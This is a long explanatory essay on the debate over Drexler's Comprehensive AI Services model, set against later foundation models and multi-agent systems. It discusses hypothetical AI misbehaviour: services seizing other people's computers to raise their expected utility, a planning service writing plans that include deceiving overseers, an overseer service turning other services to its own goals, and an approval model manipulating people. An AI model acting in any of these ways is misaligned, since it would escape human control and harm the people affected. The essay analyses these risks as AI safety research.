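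Another commenter, lemonhope, suggested testing Drexler's claim that skills have few direct links. The experiment would connect the internal layers of a network that plays a Mario video game to those of one that translates Greek, then continue training. Large weights on the connections would mean that each task benefits from the other's processing.

The commenter avturchin raised an older argument from *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen. A tool AI answers or computes on request and does not act on goals of its own. Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools for two reasons. An agent can act without waiting for a person to approve each step, which gives it an economic advantage. It can also apply its skill at choosing actions to its own thinking, by deciding which data to study, how long to work on a problem and what to look up.

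Shah, recalling the essay from memory, answered that in Drexler's model separate services improve the cognition of other services, so the collection benefits from ever-improving cognition without containing a classic agent. This answer addresses improvement between one version and the next, but it is less convincing about choices within a single task, such as which source to consult halfway through a problem. Shah still accepted Gwern's conclusion because he expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services.

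He also pointed out that a service may act in the world, as a factory robot does. Gwern's argument is therefore good evidence that developers will build systems that act, but much weaker evidence that those systems will have long-term goals. The commenter who cited the essay feared that a police force of AI services would be less effective than one made of agents, and Dai also thought this likely. Shah replied that monitoring surveillance footage is a bounded task that people were already automating. For threats that monitoring missed, he hoped that developers could split even the job of "being the police" into subtasks that no longer look like an agent's work.

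### Ngo's dilemma

Ngo summarized his objections to the model in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* by arguing that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

His first reason for thinking that weak services will not combine well comes from writing the post itself. As he wrote, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed from conversations and reading. This impression drew on much of his background knowledge and kept changing. He could not see how several services would divide the job of understanding a high-level idea, or how a single service that understood it would pass that understanding to an essay-writing service.

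Ngo allowed that AGI might have modules, but he objected to requiring that people specify, or at least understand, what each one does. He said that even on the simple tasks of 2019, learned representations outperformed hand-designed ones because people are not clever enough to know what the best ones look like. Drexler's model requires each service to have a known task. Without that condition, Ngo observed, each lobe of the human brain could be called a service, and the brain as a whole would be dangerous in all the familiar ways.

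A further difficulty for the services model is that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services needed similar faculties, combining them in one system would be more efficient, especially if that system could pick up new tasks as quickly as people do, without fresh training. Ngo thought such a system would be the kind of AGI that safety researchers had been worrying about all along, rather than a service.

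He also had broader reasons to expect agents. Humans, the only known general intelligences, are individuals with open-ended goals, and many researchers hoped to produce AGI by letting agents learn in simulated worlds, much as people learn by interacting with the real one. Shah preferred to reason from how earlier technologies had developed. Another commenter noted that evolution selected organisms for reproductive success, while researchers select programs that earn money or impress their colleagues, and saw no obvious reason why both searches should find agents.

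Ngo also suspected that researchers were biased towards agents, because people naturally think in terms of individuals with goals. He offered to withdraw the point if most researchers took AGI from supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples of correct answers, as seriously as AGI from reinforcement learning. Shah thought there were good reasons to take the supervised route less seriously, chiefly that supervised learning is limited to human performance. The rise of language models, which learn most of what they know by predicting text, later went much of the way to meeting Ngo's condition.

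The other half of the dilemma concerns services powerful enough to compete. Ngo expected companies to take people out of decisions for efficiency. Once one AI system gives strategic advice and another carries it out, and a chief executive can't improve on either, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The systems would merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

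Shah accepted the prediction for decisions that need quick reactions, such as some in war and surgery. He expected people to stay involved in strategy, at least until AI had helped solve problems on the scale of curing cancer. He compared their role to his when using Google Maps. He nearly always follows its directions but checks that they don't lead down a closed road. If the AI adviser does most of the thinking, a human check need not slow a company much, so a rival without the check would gain little.

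Ngo thought that a person in this position would matter very little, because the AI system would be doing the chief executive's job and the human would be something like a board of directors with the power to stop it. Shah answered that people have significant control over chief executives, compared with the control they would have over a superintelligent agent with a long-term goal. Both descriptions can be true, but it remains unclear how much control a board could have over an executive much cleverer than itself.

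Ngo's last objection was to the service that would coordinate the others. Something has to combine the modules when a new task comes up, and doing that well requires broad understanding of the world. An overseer service trained for this would probably have to work over very long periods to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it turned out to be goal-oriented, it could use the other services to fulfil its own goals. Ngo accepted that developers can keep many services bounded, but he was much less sure about the overseer.

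Shah replied that a service can have broad understanding and still do a bounded task, as in translation. He agreed that a service with long-term goals would be dangerous. People could still watch which services it called and limit the information it received, but they would be doing so against an adversary. Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to build the overseer out of bounded services, and Shah said he would argue the same. They agreed that their disagreement was about how far complex tasks can be decomposed, and neither could show how to decompose a task as hard as running a company.

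Ngo expected unified agents to overtake services eventually, partly because agents with long-term goals have a reason to improve themselves, while services improve only as fast as cautious people instruct them to. Shah accepted that this made faster improvement by agents more likely, but he thought the effect would be small, since developers who believe their systems are safe are not especially cautious.

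Ngo agreed with Drexler that supervised learning would transform every industry. But he predicted that services would never become good enough to do the hardest intellectual work, and that research on agents would overtake them. Shah called this a good model, but not clearly better than Drexler's.

### One model for many services

OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report appeared. Over the following years, developers learned to train foundation models, large networks that learn from very broad data and that people can then adapt cheaply to many tasks. Neither Drexler nor his critics had described quite this arrangement, and it was the first large test of their dispute.

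Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, argued in 2023 that the absence of foundation models was the main gap in Drexler's picture. The report had left him with the impression that companies would train a new model for every task, starting with the tasks that were cheapest to automate. He conceded that Drexler may not have intended this. To show why it would be wasteful, he imagined that automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion to train and another $1 billion to adapt to each task. For *n* tasks the bills, in billions of dollars, are

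separate models: 1,000 × *n*

one general model: 999 + *n*

Separate models and a single general model cost the same for one task, but for ten tasks the separate models cost $10 trillion and the general model costs $1.009 trillion. A company that had paid for the general model could automate more tasks at very little extra cost, so automation would come suddenly rather than gradually.

Barnett added that only a few firms could afford to train the best models, and that nearly every important AI system would be derived from one of those models. A flaw in a base model could then spread through the whole economy. He still expected specialised systems, because smaller models are cheaper to run. A company would want to shrink a model that only translates, but a model acting as chief executive might need to be as general as possible.

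Barnett presented all this as an update to the model and thought its core might still hold. Some of his readers thought the model needed less correction. One recalled Drexler saying he could easily imagine the whole ecosystem of services on one floor of DeepMind's building, so concentration had never been a problem for the model. Another noted that the report explicitly allows a system with a narrow job to have broad knowledge. Drexler's translator was such a system, though a network that only translates is very different from one that also writes software and answers medical questions.

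One commenter went further than Barnett and argued that events had vindicated Yudkowsky over Drexler. In the commenter's view, copies of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, had little reason to form factions because they shared the same memories and largely the same values. The commenter also pointed to three big companies with three big models, rather than an economy of small AI products that people could combine. Barnett accepted that GPT-4's lack of modularity was a point against Drexler. But he saw no sign that its copies coordinated to pursue a long-term goal, and called it "just a bounded service" of the kind Drexler had described. Barnett and the commenter agreed that the technology had become more unified but disagreed about whether it was becoming an agent, a distinction Shah had drawn in 2019.

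In the same year, Drexler reviewed his report section by section. He maintained that his abstract model fitted the facts quite well, although the technology had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated". He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but language models had shown that one general system could provide many. He conceded that this "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument that AGI agents must be more complex than services. He also wrote that general agentic systems might be more directly accessible than he had thought, and that people would probably build them.

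He did not change his view of the value of such agents. He knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents were more useful than equally capable organisations of systems with focused roles, and he attributed the interest in unitary agents to inertia, anthropomorphism and bragging rights. He thought the ease of adapting a general model to a particular job supported his view, and summed this up as "Generality facilitates specialization". He expected the best language systems to combine several models, even for tasks that involve only language.

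His readers supplied some of the arguments he said he lacked. One argued that military conflict rewards the side that observes, decides and acts fastest, and that an organisation of separate systems would be slower than a single agent. Another replied that a self-modifying system would fail acceptance testing, because the delivered product might no longer match the one engineers had tested. The first reader answered that the advantage came from keeping the full picture in one model, not from self-modification. Ngo had given the same reason for doubting that several services could write his post.

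Another reader pointed out that Drexler's argument about useful work leaves out demand from people who simply want more money. Services can do everything that productive businesses need, but these people have a use for an agent that earns money in any way it can, with hardly any supervision.

Foundation models support Shah and Ngo's view of the technology, since it did turn out to be cheaper to train shared faculties once and use them everywhere. They also give some support to Drexler's view of behaviour, since language models acquired wide knowledge mostly without acting in the world, and companies mainly sold them for separate, limited jobs.

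### Agents and teams of agents in 2025

Developers then began to train general models to act. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, directly compares the two approaches. OpenAI had entered a specialised system in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The system combined a model that had extra training in programming with a hand-written procedure for generating many candidate solutions and choosing which to submit. Competing live under the contest's rules, it placed in the 49th percentile. In a later test on the same contest, o3, a newer general model, reached the gold medal standard without any of the hand-written strategies. Shah had predicted this sequence, in which a structured system reaches the task first and a more unified one replaces it. However, programming contests suit end-to-end methods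 unusually well, because the problems are short and a computer can score every answer.

Deep research, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is harder to assign to one side. It searches the web for many minutes, adapts to what it finds, and writes a report. OpenAI trained it end to end with reinforcement learning on difficult browsing tasks, whereas an engineer following Drexler's model might have connected separate services for searching, reading and writing. The end-to-end training supports Shah's position on modularity. But each report is a separate, bounded job, so the product is also a service in Drexler's sense.

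Teams of agents provide the best recent evidence for dividing the work. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), from Anthropic, another leading developer, describes a system in which one model plans an investigation and sends several others to research different parts of it at the same time. On the company's internal test of research tasks, the team did 90.2 per cent better than a single agent that used the same model as the team's leader. The team also used about 15 times as many tokens (the small units of text that language models process) as an ordinary chat, so part of its advantage came from processing more text. Anthropic warned that the method suits tasks with independent parts better than most programming work, in which the parts depend on one another.

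Yubin Kim and colleagues tested the same question more systematically in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They compared a single agent with four kinds of multi-agent team, in 180 configurations. On financial analysis, which agents can split into parallel parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.9 per cent better than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent.

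The gains on parallel work support Drexler's view that specialisation and delegation help, while the losses on sequential work support Ngo, whose example was writing an essay, a task in which every part depends on the whole. The teams differ somewhat from what either described in 2019. Their members are general models, often copies of one another, and the coordinating model decides how to divide the work as it proceeds. Drexler's critics were right that people would not need to design the division in advance. The members report to one another largely in ordinary language, so people can read much of their communication, as Drexler hoped. But the coordinator is the overseer that Ngo worried about, a model with broad knowledge that plans the work and directs the others. Its tasks are still bounded, and whether they remain so depends on how long its owners let it run and what they ask it to achieve.

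## What did readers find unclear?

Shah had just finished reading Drexler's report for the third or fourth time when he wrote his summary. He later said he had reread it because he had so much trouble understanding it. Unlike most readers, he had also seen the drafts and talked with Drexler.

The report was hard to follow partly because of how it was written. Drexler had joined many separate documents together and preferred publishing them to spending more months on them, and his haste led to errors. The acknowledgements give the wrong number for his section on collusion, and one footnote reads "Section ??: ??". His sentences are also dense. In section 32 he writes that "risk-averse generalizations of robust blue-team security measures" can inform security policy, which seems to mean that defenders should take the measures that worked in exercises and add a margin of safety. Owen Cotton-Barratt,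 whom Drexler thanks in the report, later wrote a guide to reading him that explains why people struggle.

Some difficulties would have remained even with better prose. In the comments on Shah's post, Wei Dai asked for a step in Drexler's argument that he could not find, and Shah spent much of a long exchange looking for it.

### Where does the time to prepare come from?

In section 32, Drexler argues that a well-prepared world could live with dangerous AGI agents. His argument relies on a period of "unopposed preparation", in which defenders use strong services to get ready, but Dai did not see why there would be such a period. Dai argued that someone could build an agent by joining services together, or hire services to help design one, as soon as the services existed. Agents would then appear at almost the same time as superintelligent services, and the defenders would get no head start.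 Dai pointed out that Drexler argues only that such services *can* come before agents, and he doubted that they would do so by a significant margin.

In Section 32, on unopposed preparation, Drexler does not explain why nobody would interfere or get there first. He writes instead about the enormous resources a civilisation could devote to its security, and about why a superintelligent agent would have no monopoly of power in a prepared world. The preparation he describes is also a very large job. Contests between simulated attackers and defenders would have to cover nearly every possible important technology, at least as designs. Somebody would then have to build and install the surveillance and security services, and Drexler does not estimate how long any of this would take.

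Elsewhere in the report, Drexler grants Dai's premise, saying that combinations of services could reproduce the behaviour of a unified AGI system and that a world with comprehensive services could build AGI agents on request "absent imposed constraints". Somebody would have to enforce those constraints before the first agent was built, yet enforcing them is much of what the defences are for.

Shah suggested that nobody would have a reason to build the agent, because services could do anything it could do. He was speaking for Drexler, but he himself expected unified agents to work better. Dai replied that the chance to take over the world before the defences were ready would give many people a strong reason to build it. Shah guessed that Drexler would deny that an agent gave anyone this chance, because it would not be much more capable than the services around it. People might still try to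 take over the world with services alone, but Shah thought Drexler was writing only about accidents with agents, not malicious use.

Dai did not accept this reading, because Drexler had written at length about special preparations. If agents were no stronger than services, Dai argued, Drexler could have described how policing and military defence would work against people armed with services, and added that the same defences would stop an agent.

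Drexler's text supports Dai on both points. He says that a superintelligent agent would hold no decisive advantage in a *prepared* world. That balance of power results from the preparation, so it cannot show that people will have time to prepare. He also wants security that holds "regardless of the preferences of unaligned or hostile actors", which covers more than accidents, and in the next section he counts building dangerous agents among the risks from bad actors.

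### Not earlier, or later?

Dai's best guess was that Drexler expected agents to be delayed because he thought they would need conceptual breakthroughs. Drexler mentions the need for breakthroughs three times in section 12 but does not argue for it there. When Dai asked whether Shah understood the reasoning, Shah answered, "I doubt I will ever be able to confidently answer yes to that question."

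Shah then added his own argument that all the techniques of the time produced systems that optimise over a limited period, and that nobody knew how to use them to build a system with long-term goals. Dai replied that nobody knew how to use them for many other things either, including some that comprehensive services would need. He asked why this breakthrough should come later than the others.

Shah shared the intuition that very long-term planning was harder in some fundamental way, but he was not sure why. The intuition may have come partly from machine learning seeming very good at learning tasks and very bad at explicit reasoning. Services could make up for this weakness by using good simulators, pooling data from many copies of a system, or trying many designs and keeping the best. Another possible source was that people tend to build things from parts they can understand and predict,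 which suits a collection of services better than very long-term planning.

Dai still found Drexler's model confusing. He asked whether it was fair to say that this point was important but that Drexler had failed to argue it convincingly. Shah agreed that it was important, and that the arguments were not strong enough that everyone should believe Drexler's position. But Shah said Drexler had supported it, though not in the terms people on the forum normally used. After skimming the table of contents, he pointed Dai to sections 1, 8, 12, 13, 17 and 38.

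Dai answered that most of these sections show only that agents will not come *earlier* than comprehensive services. A little notation makes the difference plain. Let *S* be the date at which services become strong enough to design the defences, *D* the time that designing and installing them takes, and *A* the date of the first dangerous agent. The defenders finish in time only if

*A* ≥ *S* + *D*.

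Dai read most of the sections as supporting only *A* ≥ *S*. If *A* equals *S*, there is no preparation. Very capable services would shorten *D*, but they would also help anyone who wanted to build the agent. Drexler's strongest argument is that the defenders would have far greater resources, but that helps only if they start at about the same time as their opponents.

The one exception Dai found was section 13, where Drexler says that, to fit the classic picture, general abilities must be "integrated into a single, autonomous, self-modifying agent". Dai asked why this should add much complexity. He suggested that someone could connect a plan maker to a plan executer and give them internet access, so that the system could call on other services as needed. He set alignment aside because he assumed somebody would be willing to build an unaligned agent if it was easy.

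Section 13 of Drexler's report gives Dai little reason to change his mind. Drexler mostly argues there against the idea that an agent would be *simpler* than a collection of services. After mentioning integration, he adds the difficulty of aligning the agent's behaviour with human goals, a difficulty that Dai's reckless builder ignores. The service that Drexler expects to coordinate the others would also have already done much of the integration.

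Shah thought that Drexler would not call Dai's assembly an AGI agent. As he understood it, Drexler's AGI agent is a single system trained as a whole to pursue one goal about the entire future of the universe. The assembly is not trained that way, and its aims depend on what someone asks the plan maker to do. Shah admitted that this difference did not clearly solve any major problem, but thought it made some safety measures possible. People could read the plan before it was carried out, or check it against a model of what humans approve of.

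The integrated agent would have no separate plan to read, and it would not let anyone change its goal. To supervise it effectively, a model of human approval might have to be another such agent. The approval model would then pursue its own accuracy as a literal goal, perhaps by manipulating people to make their approval easier to predict.

Shah's distinction makes it more plausible that agents in Drexler's strict sense will come late, but it does not show that defenders will have time to prepare. If a system that makes plans can do great harm when connected to one that carries them out, defenders face a threat as soon as somebody connects the two.

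The commenter litvand argued that *any* form of safe AI would need a head start, because its goals are more complicated and human oversight takes time. Services would therefore be no worse off than a carefully aligned agent, and would get their head start more easily if they did come first. This is a fair point when comparing strategies, but it assumes that services would come first, which Dai was questioning.

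Another reader, who had watched a 40-minute talk by Drexler, reported a different reason for expecting peace: powerful actors would not try to take over the world because others with similar services could stop them. The reader doubted that this balance would last. A country might make a secret advance in AI hardware and run services that nobody else could, or the services might report that whoever moved first was certain to succeed.

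### A plan to cure cancer

Dai's assembly needs a plan maker, so he and Shah had to settle whether a plan maker counts as a service. Dai had assumed that long-term strategic planners of the kind Drexler describes in section 27 would be available as services. He imagined someone asking one for a plan to cure cancer, and asked why being bounded would alone stop the service from producing a plan that causes human extinction, including steps for deceiving anyone who might interfere.

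A person could read such a plan and reject it. But in Dai's example, the builder wants to make an agent as quickly and efficiently as possible, so they have removed the part of the planner that makes its plans suitable for people and optimised the planner to write plans for machines to carry out.

Shah conceded that he had "definitely said the wrong thing" about why such a service would be safe. He now placed the dangerous subgoals "one level up", in the plan the service creates rather than in the service itself. He felt this made the problem qualitatively different and easier to address, but could not really say why. One possible reason was that the subgoals appear only if somebody tells the planner to maximise an outcome, and a client could instead ask it to do something "interpreted pragmatically and not literally". He also expected a plan to be easier to examine than the inside of an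 agent. If checking was easy enough, it might become normal practice. Dai replied that he only vaguely understood these points.

Shah's distinction is sound, but it gives less protection than he hoped. If a program writes a computer virus in ten seconds and then stops, its own behaviour is bounded, but the virus can still spread for years. The same is true of a planner if somebody carries out its plans without reading them.

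Peter McCluskey, who was about to publish his own review, thought that Dai's example did not match section 27 at all, and that Drexler would call such a use of a planner too dangerous. He found "plan maker" ambiguous because it left open whether the planner had a bounded goal. He wrote that the model was more than a way to structure software, and also required "some not-yet-common sense about what goals to give the software". "Cure cancer" seemed to him too broad a goal for Drexler to consider safe, and he thought people would have to break it into narrower tasks.

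After rereading the text, McCluskey decided that Drexler had a more complex arrangement in mind, in which senior decision makers would have a strategic planning service powerful enough to produce plans with dangerously broad goals. They would probably restrict access to it. He suspected that Drexler had been deliberately vague about how many safeguards the service would contain. Shah counted a plan maker as a service under the ordinary definition and meant all his claims about services to apply to it.

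Different parts of the report support each of McCluskey's readings. Section 28, on biomedical research, supports the first. Drexler divides the work there into many jobs under human oversight and advises leaving general problems of value alignment alone until someone has solved them. Section 27 supports the second, since it describes AI systems that can find strategic options with superhuman speed and quality while a person chooses among them.

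Drexler also says that the planner in section 27 needs no utility function over states of the world. It can compare options by Pareto criteria, dropping an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Suppose plan X cures 60 per cent of patients and endangers nobody else, plan Y cures 80 per cent but might start an epidemic, and plan Z cures 50 per cent with the same epidemic risk as Y. The planner drops Z, because Y cures more patients at the same risk, and presents X and Y to the person who decides.

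A rule like this does not remove dangerous plans. A plan that ended cancer by killing everyone could stay on the list, because no other plan would score higher on eliminating the disease. Drexler's protection comes from the person who reads the list and from a check he describes for design services, which uses a model of human disapproval to discard options with predictable and very bad side effects. The builder in Dai's example has removed that person and has no reason to add the check.

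Drexler's argument that people will keep control of strategy does not apply to this builder either. He expects senior decision makers to keep their authority because giving it up would bring growing risks for slight benefits. Someone with little power who wants much more has different incentives. In section 28 he writes that, if safety need not slow development much, "unsafe development is best viewed as a bad-actor risk". The model can therefore treat Dai's builder as a bad actor, but Drexler again relies on the security services to deal with bad actors, and they need time to prepare.

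In McCluskey's second reading, another defence is to keep the powerful planner away from the public. He presumed that nobody could assemble a dangerous agent from the remaining services. Combining a self-driving car, Google Translate, an aircraft designer and a theorem prover did not sound dangerous to him, but he wanted something more convincing than "I spent a few minutes looking for risks, and didn't find any". He concluded in his review that the model would depend quite heavily on human judgement about which tasks to assign, and that it did not look very close to an "idiot-proof framework". He thought experts could probably find a safe way to use it, but only with significant trial and error.

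### What "bounded" limits

Dai's cancer example depends on the meaning of "bounded", which Drexler and his readers applied to several different things. In his definition, Drexler applied it to results, resources and time. Shah had also written of a service's "bounded utility function". In mathematics, a utility function *U* is bounded if there is some number *M* such that *U*(*o*) lies between −*M* and *M* for every outcome *o*. The commenter ESRogs at first read the phrase this way and asked McCluskey, who had tried to clarify it, whether he meant something else.

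A limit on the size of the utility gives no safety. Imagine a service that receives a utility of 1 if it finishes its task correctly and 0 if it does not. Its chance of success is 0.990 with its own computers and 0.999 if it also takes over other people's. The expected utilities are

own computers: 0.990 × 1 = 0.990

other people's as well: 0.999 × 1 = 0.999

An expected utility maximiser would take over the other computers, even though no outcome is worth more than 1 to it.

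In the comments on his own post, Ngo asked whether a service would seize more resources for its bounded goal if it saw that it could. He argued that a service that would not was not rational with respect to that goal, while one that would seemed unsafe and did not meet Drexler's condition of bounded resources. Shah answered that it would. He had in mind a limit on time, and hoped that a service could not seize many resources and use them productively before the time ran out. That hope weakens as systems get faster.

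McCluskey used "bounded utility function" in yet another sense, to mean that a system's goals cover only limited parts of space and time. The goal of a finished neural network covers only the particular numbers it outputs, and he saw this as an implicit goal that people infer from understanding the system. He pointed to Drexler's phrase "bounded scope and duration" and admitted that "bounded utility function" was not an ideal name. This sense best supports Drexler's argument about the translator, which has no goal beyond the present sentence.

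It can be hard to check whether a system's goal is narrow. In his review, McCluskey described software that waits for a command, produces a result and returns to its earlier state as a clear case of a narrow system, and a general agent designed to maximise a company's share price as a clear case of the opposite. But some narrow software has to remember things, and he found that this made it complicated to say whether its goal was still narrow. He was unsure how to classify Siri and Alexa, because their makers had some incentive to give them goals reaching well into the future so that they would adapt to each customer.

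Nobody in these exchanges thought that a service must have limited knowledge. One reader asked Shah whether the model assumed that a generally intelligent system, such as the service that creates other services, could work towards a bounded task. He replied that it did, but that no single service could do everything. For example, the service that creates other services could edit genomes only by creating another service that learned how. The table sets out the different meanings.

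| What the bound limits | Who used it this way | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Drexler, Shah | Seizing resources that pay off before the deadline |
| Resources | Drexler | Who enforces the limit on a very capable system |
| What the system cares about | Drexler, McCluskey | How to recognise a narrow goal, above all in a system with memory |
| Range of tasks | Shah | What several services can do in combination |
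| Size of the utility | ESRogs, as a first interpretation | Almost everything, including seizing resources |

### Is "service" any clearer than "AGI"?

Ngo worried that Drexler had replaced the fuzzy idea of AGI with an equally fuzzy idea of a service, which made sense in 2019 but might not for much more powerful technology. Dai went further and argued that "AGI" was the clearer term. He took it to mean something that approximates an expected utility maximiser, which he thought described a fairly small and compact group of possible systems. Services, in his view, ranged from image classifiers to strategic planners, advisers and AI researchers, with no clear line between the later examples and AGI.

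Ngo objected to making expected utility maximisation part of the definition of AGI. He saw it as a trait AGI might have, and thought the first system able to do everything people expect of AGI might lack it. Shah pointed out that Drexler's target was the "AGI *agent*", for which Dai's description was reasonable. Under Ngo's broader definition, a complete collection of services would itself be AGI. A later commenter recalled Drexler saying in conversation that comprehensive services were indeed a form of AGI, though not an agent-like one.

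Shah also doubted that Dai's definition was crisp. Taken literally, he said, it was empty, because all behaviour maximises *some* expected utility. Dai admitted that he had oversimplified, and redefined an AGI agent as one that uses a wide range of abilities to try to direct the future according to some order of preference. Shah answered that one could describe a calculator as having preferences, but the description would be useless. He thought it was nearly as poor a description of the systems that reinforcement learning then produced, which carried out learned behaviour and could not easily adjust when circumstances changed. He thought the description fitted better if it covered both the system and its training process. He concluded that "AGI agent" was only somewhat crisper than "service".

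Planning does not separate the two cleanly either. Another commenter under Shah's post observed that people think of Google Maps as a tool, although it searches for the best route and can plan around obstacles that its map can represent. A thermostat is much simpler, yet it gets its information more directly from the real world.

Drexler had conceded in the report that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. McCluskey thought machine learning developers could still explain the distinction to one another well enough to agree on the cases that matter, though it might be hard to explain to the public. The blurred boundary is a minor problem for Drexler's forecast but a bigger one for his advice, because a developer who wants to build only safe services has to know when a planner with memory and access to other services has become an unsafe agent.

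### Which services will come first?

Dai's complaint about the three short paragraphs on human safety problems also came to be about timing. He wanted people to ask how to design systems of humans and AI to minimise total risk, although he acknowledged that many other safety researchers also discussed only misuse. Drexler comes nearest to the subject in his section on risks, where he mentions addictive games, comfortable "filter bubbles" and messages that people optimise for appeal without regard to truth. He says that limiting the damage raises "potentially intractable questions at the interface of values and policy", but he does not discuss them further.

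Dai could not see how to build one of the services Shah had suggested as a remedy, which would estimate how disruptive a new technology will be. He wrote that there is little data to train on, and that past cases may be a poor guide to new technologies in new social conditions. A narrow system would easily miss consequences nobody had seen before. A general-purpose reasoner might do better, but by the time one existed, AI would already have created many technologies that are risky for people to face. Such a reasoner could also replace many of the separate services, in which case the world would have moved past Drexler's model.

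Shah admitted that he could not say how to build the service either. He took the model as a broad extrapolation that AI, which had been handling more and more complex tasks, would probably continue to do so one domain at a time. He compared it to iterated amplification, a proposal for training AI on hard questions by repeatedly breaking them into easier ones until a basic system can answer them. Dai accepted the comparison and used it to explain his worry that the services that matter most for safety might be high in this tree of tasks, or outside it, while the lower ones would already be available and hard to restrict. Shah thought that this seemed right and that nobody was arguing against it.

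In a comment on Ngo's post, Dai turned the worry into a general objection. He argued that we can't judge whether a world of services would be safe without knowing whether the services that reduce risk will arrive before those that increase it. That requires a detailed account of how the services depend on one another and on advances in algorithms, concepts and computing power, which he thought the report lacked. He guessed that services that increase risk would probably come first, because many of them could be narrow technical problem solvers, while those that reduce risk, especially those that address human safety problems, often seemed to need advanced general reasoning. He concluded that a world of services would be quite unsafe and hard to make safe, whereas AGI would be highly unsafe by default but safety research might fix it.

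Ngo ended his post by saying it was worth looking for ways to make Drexler's scenario more likely. After reading Dai's comment, he withdrew the passage, calling it shallow, and promised a more measured conclusion.

Dai was right that Drexler does not forecast the order in which services will arrive. Drexler discusses at length whether services will come before agents, but when comparing services with each other he mostly notes that the same technology could serve both attack and defence. He does recommend influencing the order, by favouring research on tools for detecting dangerous actors and on the predictive models of human approval he proposed. Developers could train those models on existing records, so at least one useful safeguard might come early. But a model trained on past opinions is least reliable on questions nobody has yet formed an opinion about, and those were the cases that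 troubled Dai.

Dai had expected a general-purpose reasoner to replace many separate services, and in the following years a single general language model did come to provide many of them. When the same model can explain the dangers of a new technology and help someone develop it, the helpful service and the risky one become available together. The harder problem is then how to limit who can use the lower branches of the tree, which Dai had also raised.

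## How did bloggers with wider audiences review it, and did they think it new?

Many of the people who argued with Shah and Ngo in early 2019 struggled with the report, even though they already knew the debate about AI agents. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Slate Star Codex covered medicine, politics and much else, explained the report to a wider public. His *Book Review* appeared on 27 August 2019 and drew 254 comments. Alexander thought that work on AI safety had become harder for outsiders to follow since Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and he welcomed a long report with a different picture of the future. But he found Drexler less readable than Bostrom and complained that the claims "start sounding the same after a while".

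### A translator, a car, a crane and a gun

Alexander sums up Drexler's argument with the question "what if future AI looks a lot like current AI, but better?" A superintelligent Google Translate might know hundreds of languages and handle multilingual puns, but it would not want to take over the world, or even to become a better translator. Alexander imagines similar services that make films to suit a viewer's taste, design power plants or run presidential campaigns. Each is far better than any person at its own job but useless for the others.

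Alexander draws an analogy with machines. A human body can run, lift and fight because evolution had to fit all of these abilities into one animal, while engineers could build the car, the crane and the gun separately. He thinks intelligence will probably go the same way. Evolution packed writing, inventing and planning into one mind, along with goals and drives, but in 2019 nobody had a reason to write a single AI that both translated languages and played Go.

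The commenter alexmennen replied that having separate machines "didn't stop us from combining them", and a tank does combine a vehicle with a gun. A bigger weakness of the analogy is that a car and a crane share few parts, whereas translating, writing and programming draw on much of the same knowledge. Foundation models use that overlap, so this part of the review is less convincing now.

Alexander gives Drexler's containment claim more prominence than the earlier reviewers did. He says the most important point is that services could help protect the world from hostile AI by noticing rogue agents, planning against them and designing weapons to fight them. He also correctly reports that Drexler expects somebody to build a dangerous agent eventually, "if only for the lulz". But he writes that Drexler *hopes* strong services will exist by then, whereas Drexler had argued that they would. Wei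 Dai had questioned Drexler's argument about the timing at length.

### What a reader of the review would have missed

Alexander differs most from the report in how he describes AI research. He writes that superintelligent services would not improve themselves, and that human researchers would still have to build something new from the insights of AI research services. He says automating every part of AI research might be possible in theory, but would be "a weird idiosyncratic project that wouldn't be anybody's first choice".

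Drexler's model starts from R&D automation, and he saw "no obvious limits" to the pace of development it could bring. Alexander describes automating AI research as an oddity, but Drexler wanted people to do more of it, and he lists a shift of research effort towards it among the near-term implications of his model.

The passage has some basis, since no single service in the model rewrites itself and Drexler thought full automation was relatively distant. Alexander seems to have read what Drexler wrote about the early stages as a lasting limit.

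The mistake makes the model seem less alarming. Drexler warned that both familiar and extreme risks could arrive sooner than people expected, although he thought them relatively avoidable. He argued that the belief that an intelligence explosion must wait for self-improving agents encouraged "skepticism and complacency" about superintelligence. Someone who read only the review could easily conclude that there would be no explosion without such agents, which is the complacency Drexler was criticising.

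Alexander also doesn't explain why the services are *comprehensive*. He writes that nobody could ask the campaign service to design a rocket, any more than they could ask Photoshop to run a spreadsheet. That is true of each service, but the whole collection can develop new ones. Drexler expected the structure of complex services to be "neither atomized nor monolithic". Alexander describes an atomised version, so he doesn't explain why Drexler's title includes the words "general intelligence".

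Alexander also says that services would just map inputs to outputs in a specific domain, but Drexler allows for much more active products. In his abstract, he describes agents as one class of the products that provide services, and elsewhere he expects services to include adaptive agents that developers build for particular tasks and can upgrade. He objects to unstable agents that transform themselves without limit.

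The review's discussion of misuse has a smaller gap. Alexander raises Paul Christiano's worry that AI will be better at measurable goals, such as winning clicks, than at vague ones, such as giving a website's users something of real value. He says that Drexler does not specifically discuss this, and he does not mention Drexler's predictive models of human approval, which would be a partial remedy. They might make a vague goal easier to measure, but a company that profits from clicks would still need a reason to use them.

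### Three things Alexander could not settle

Alexander then sets out three issues that confused him. He observes that some tasks, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack, have few past examples to train on. People handle them with common sense, which they presumably have because they know a little about thousands of subjects. As Alexander understands him, Drexler agrees that such work may need systems that have fairly complete models of the world and can learn as they go, but denies that these systems have to be agents. Alexander asks whether Drexler is right. This account of Drexler's view fits poorly with the examples of the car, the crane and the gun, because it describes a service with very general abilities.

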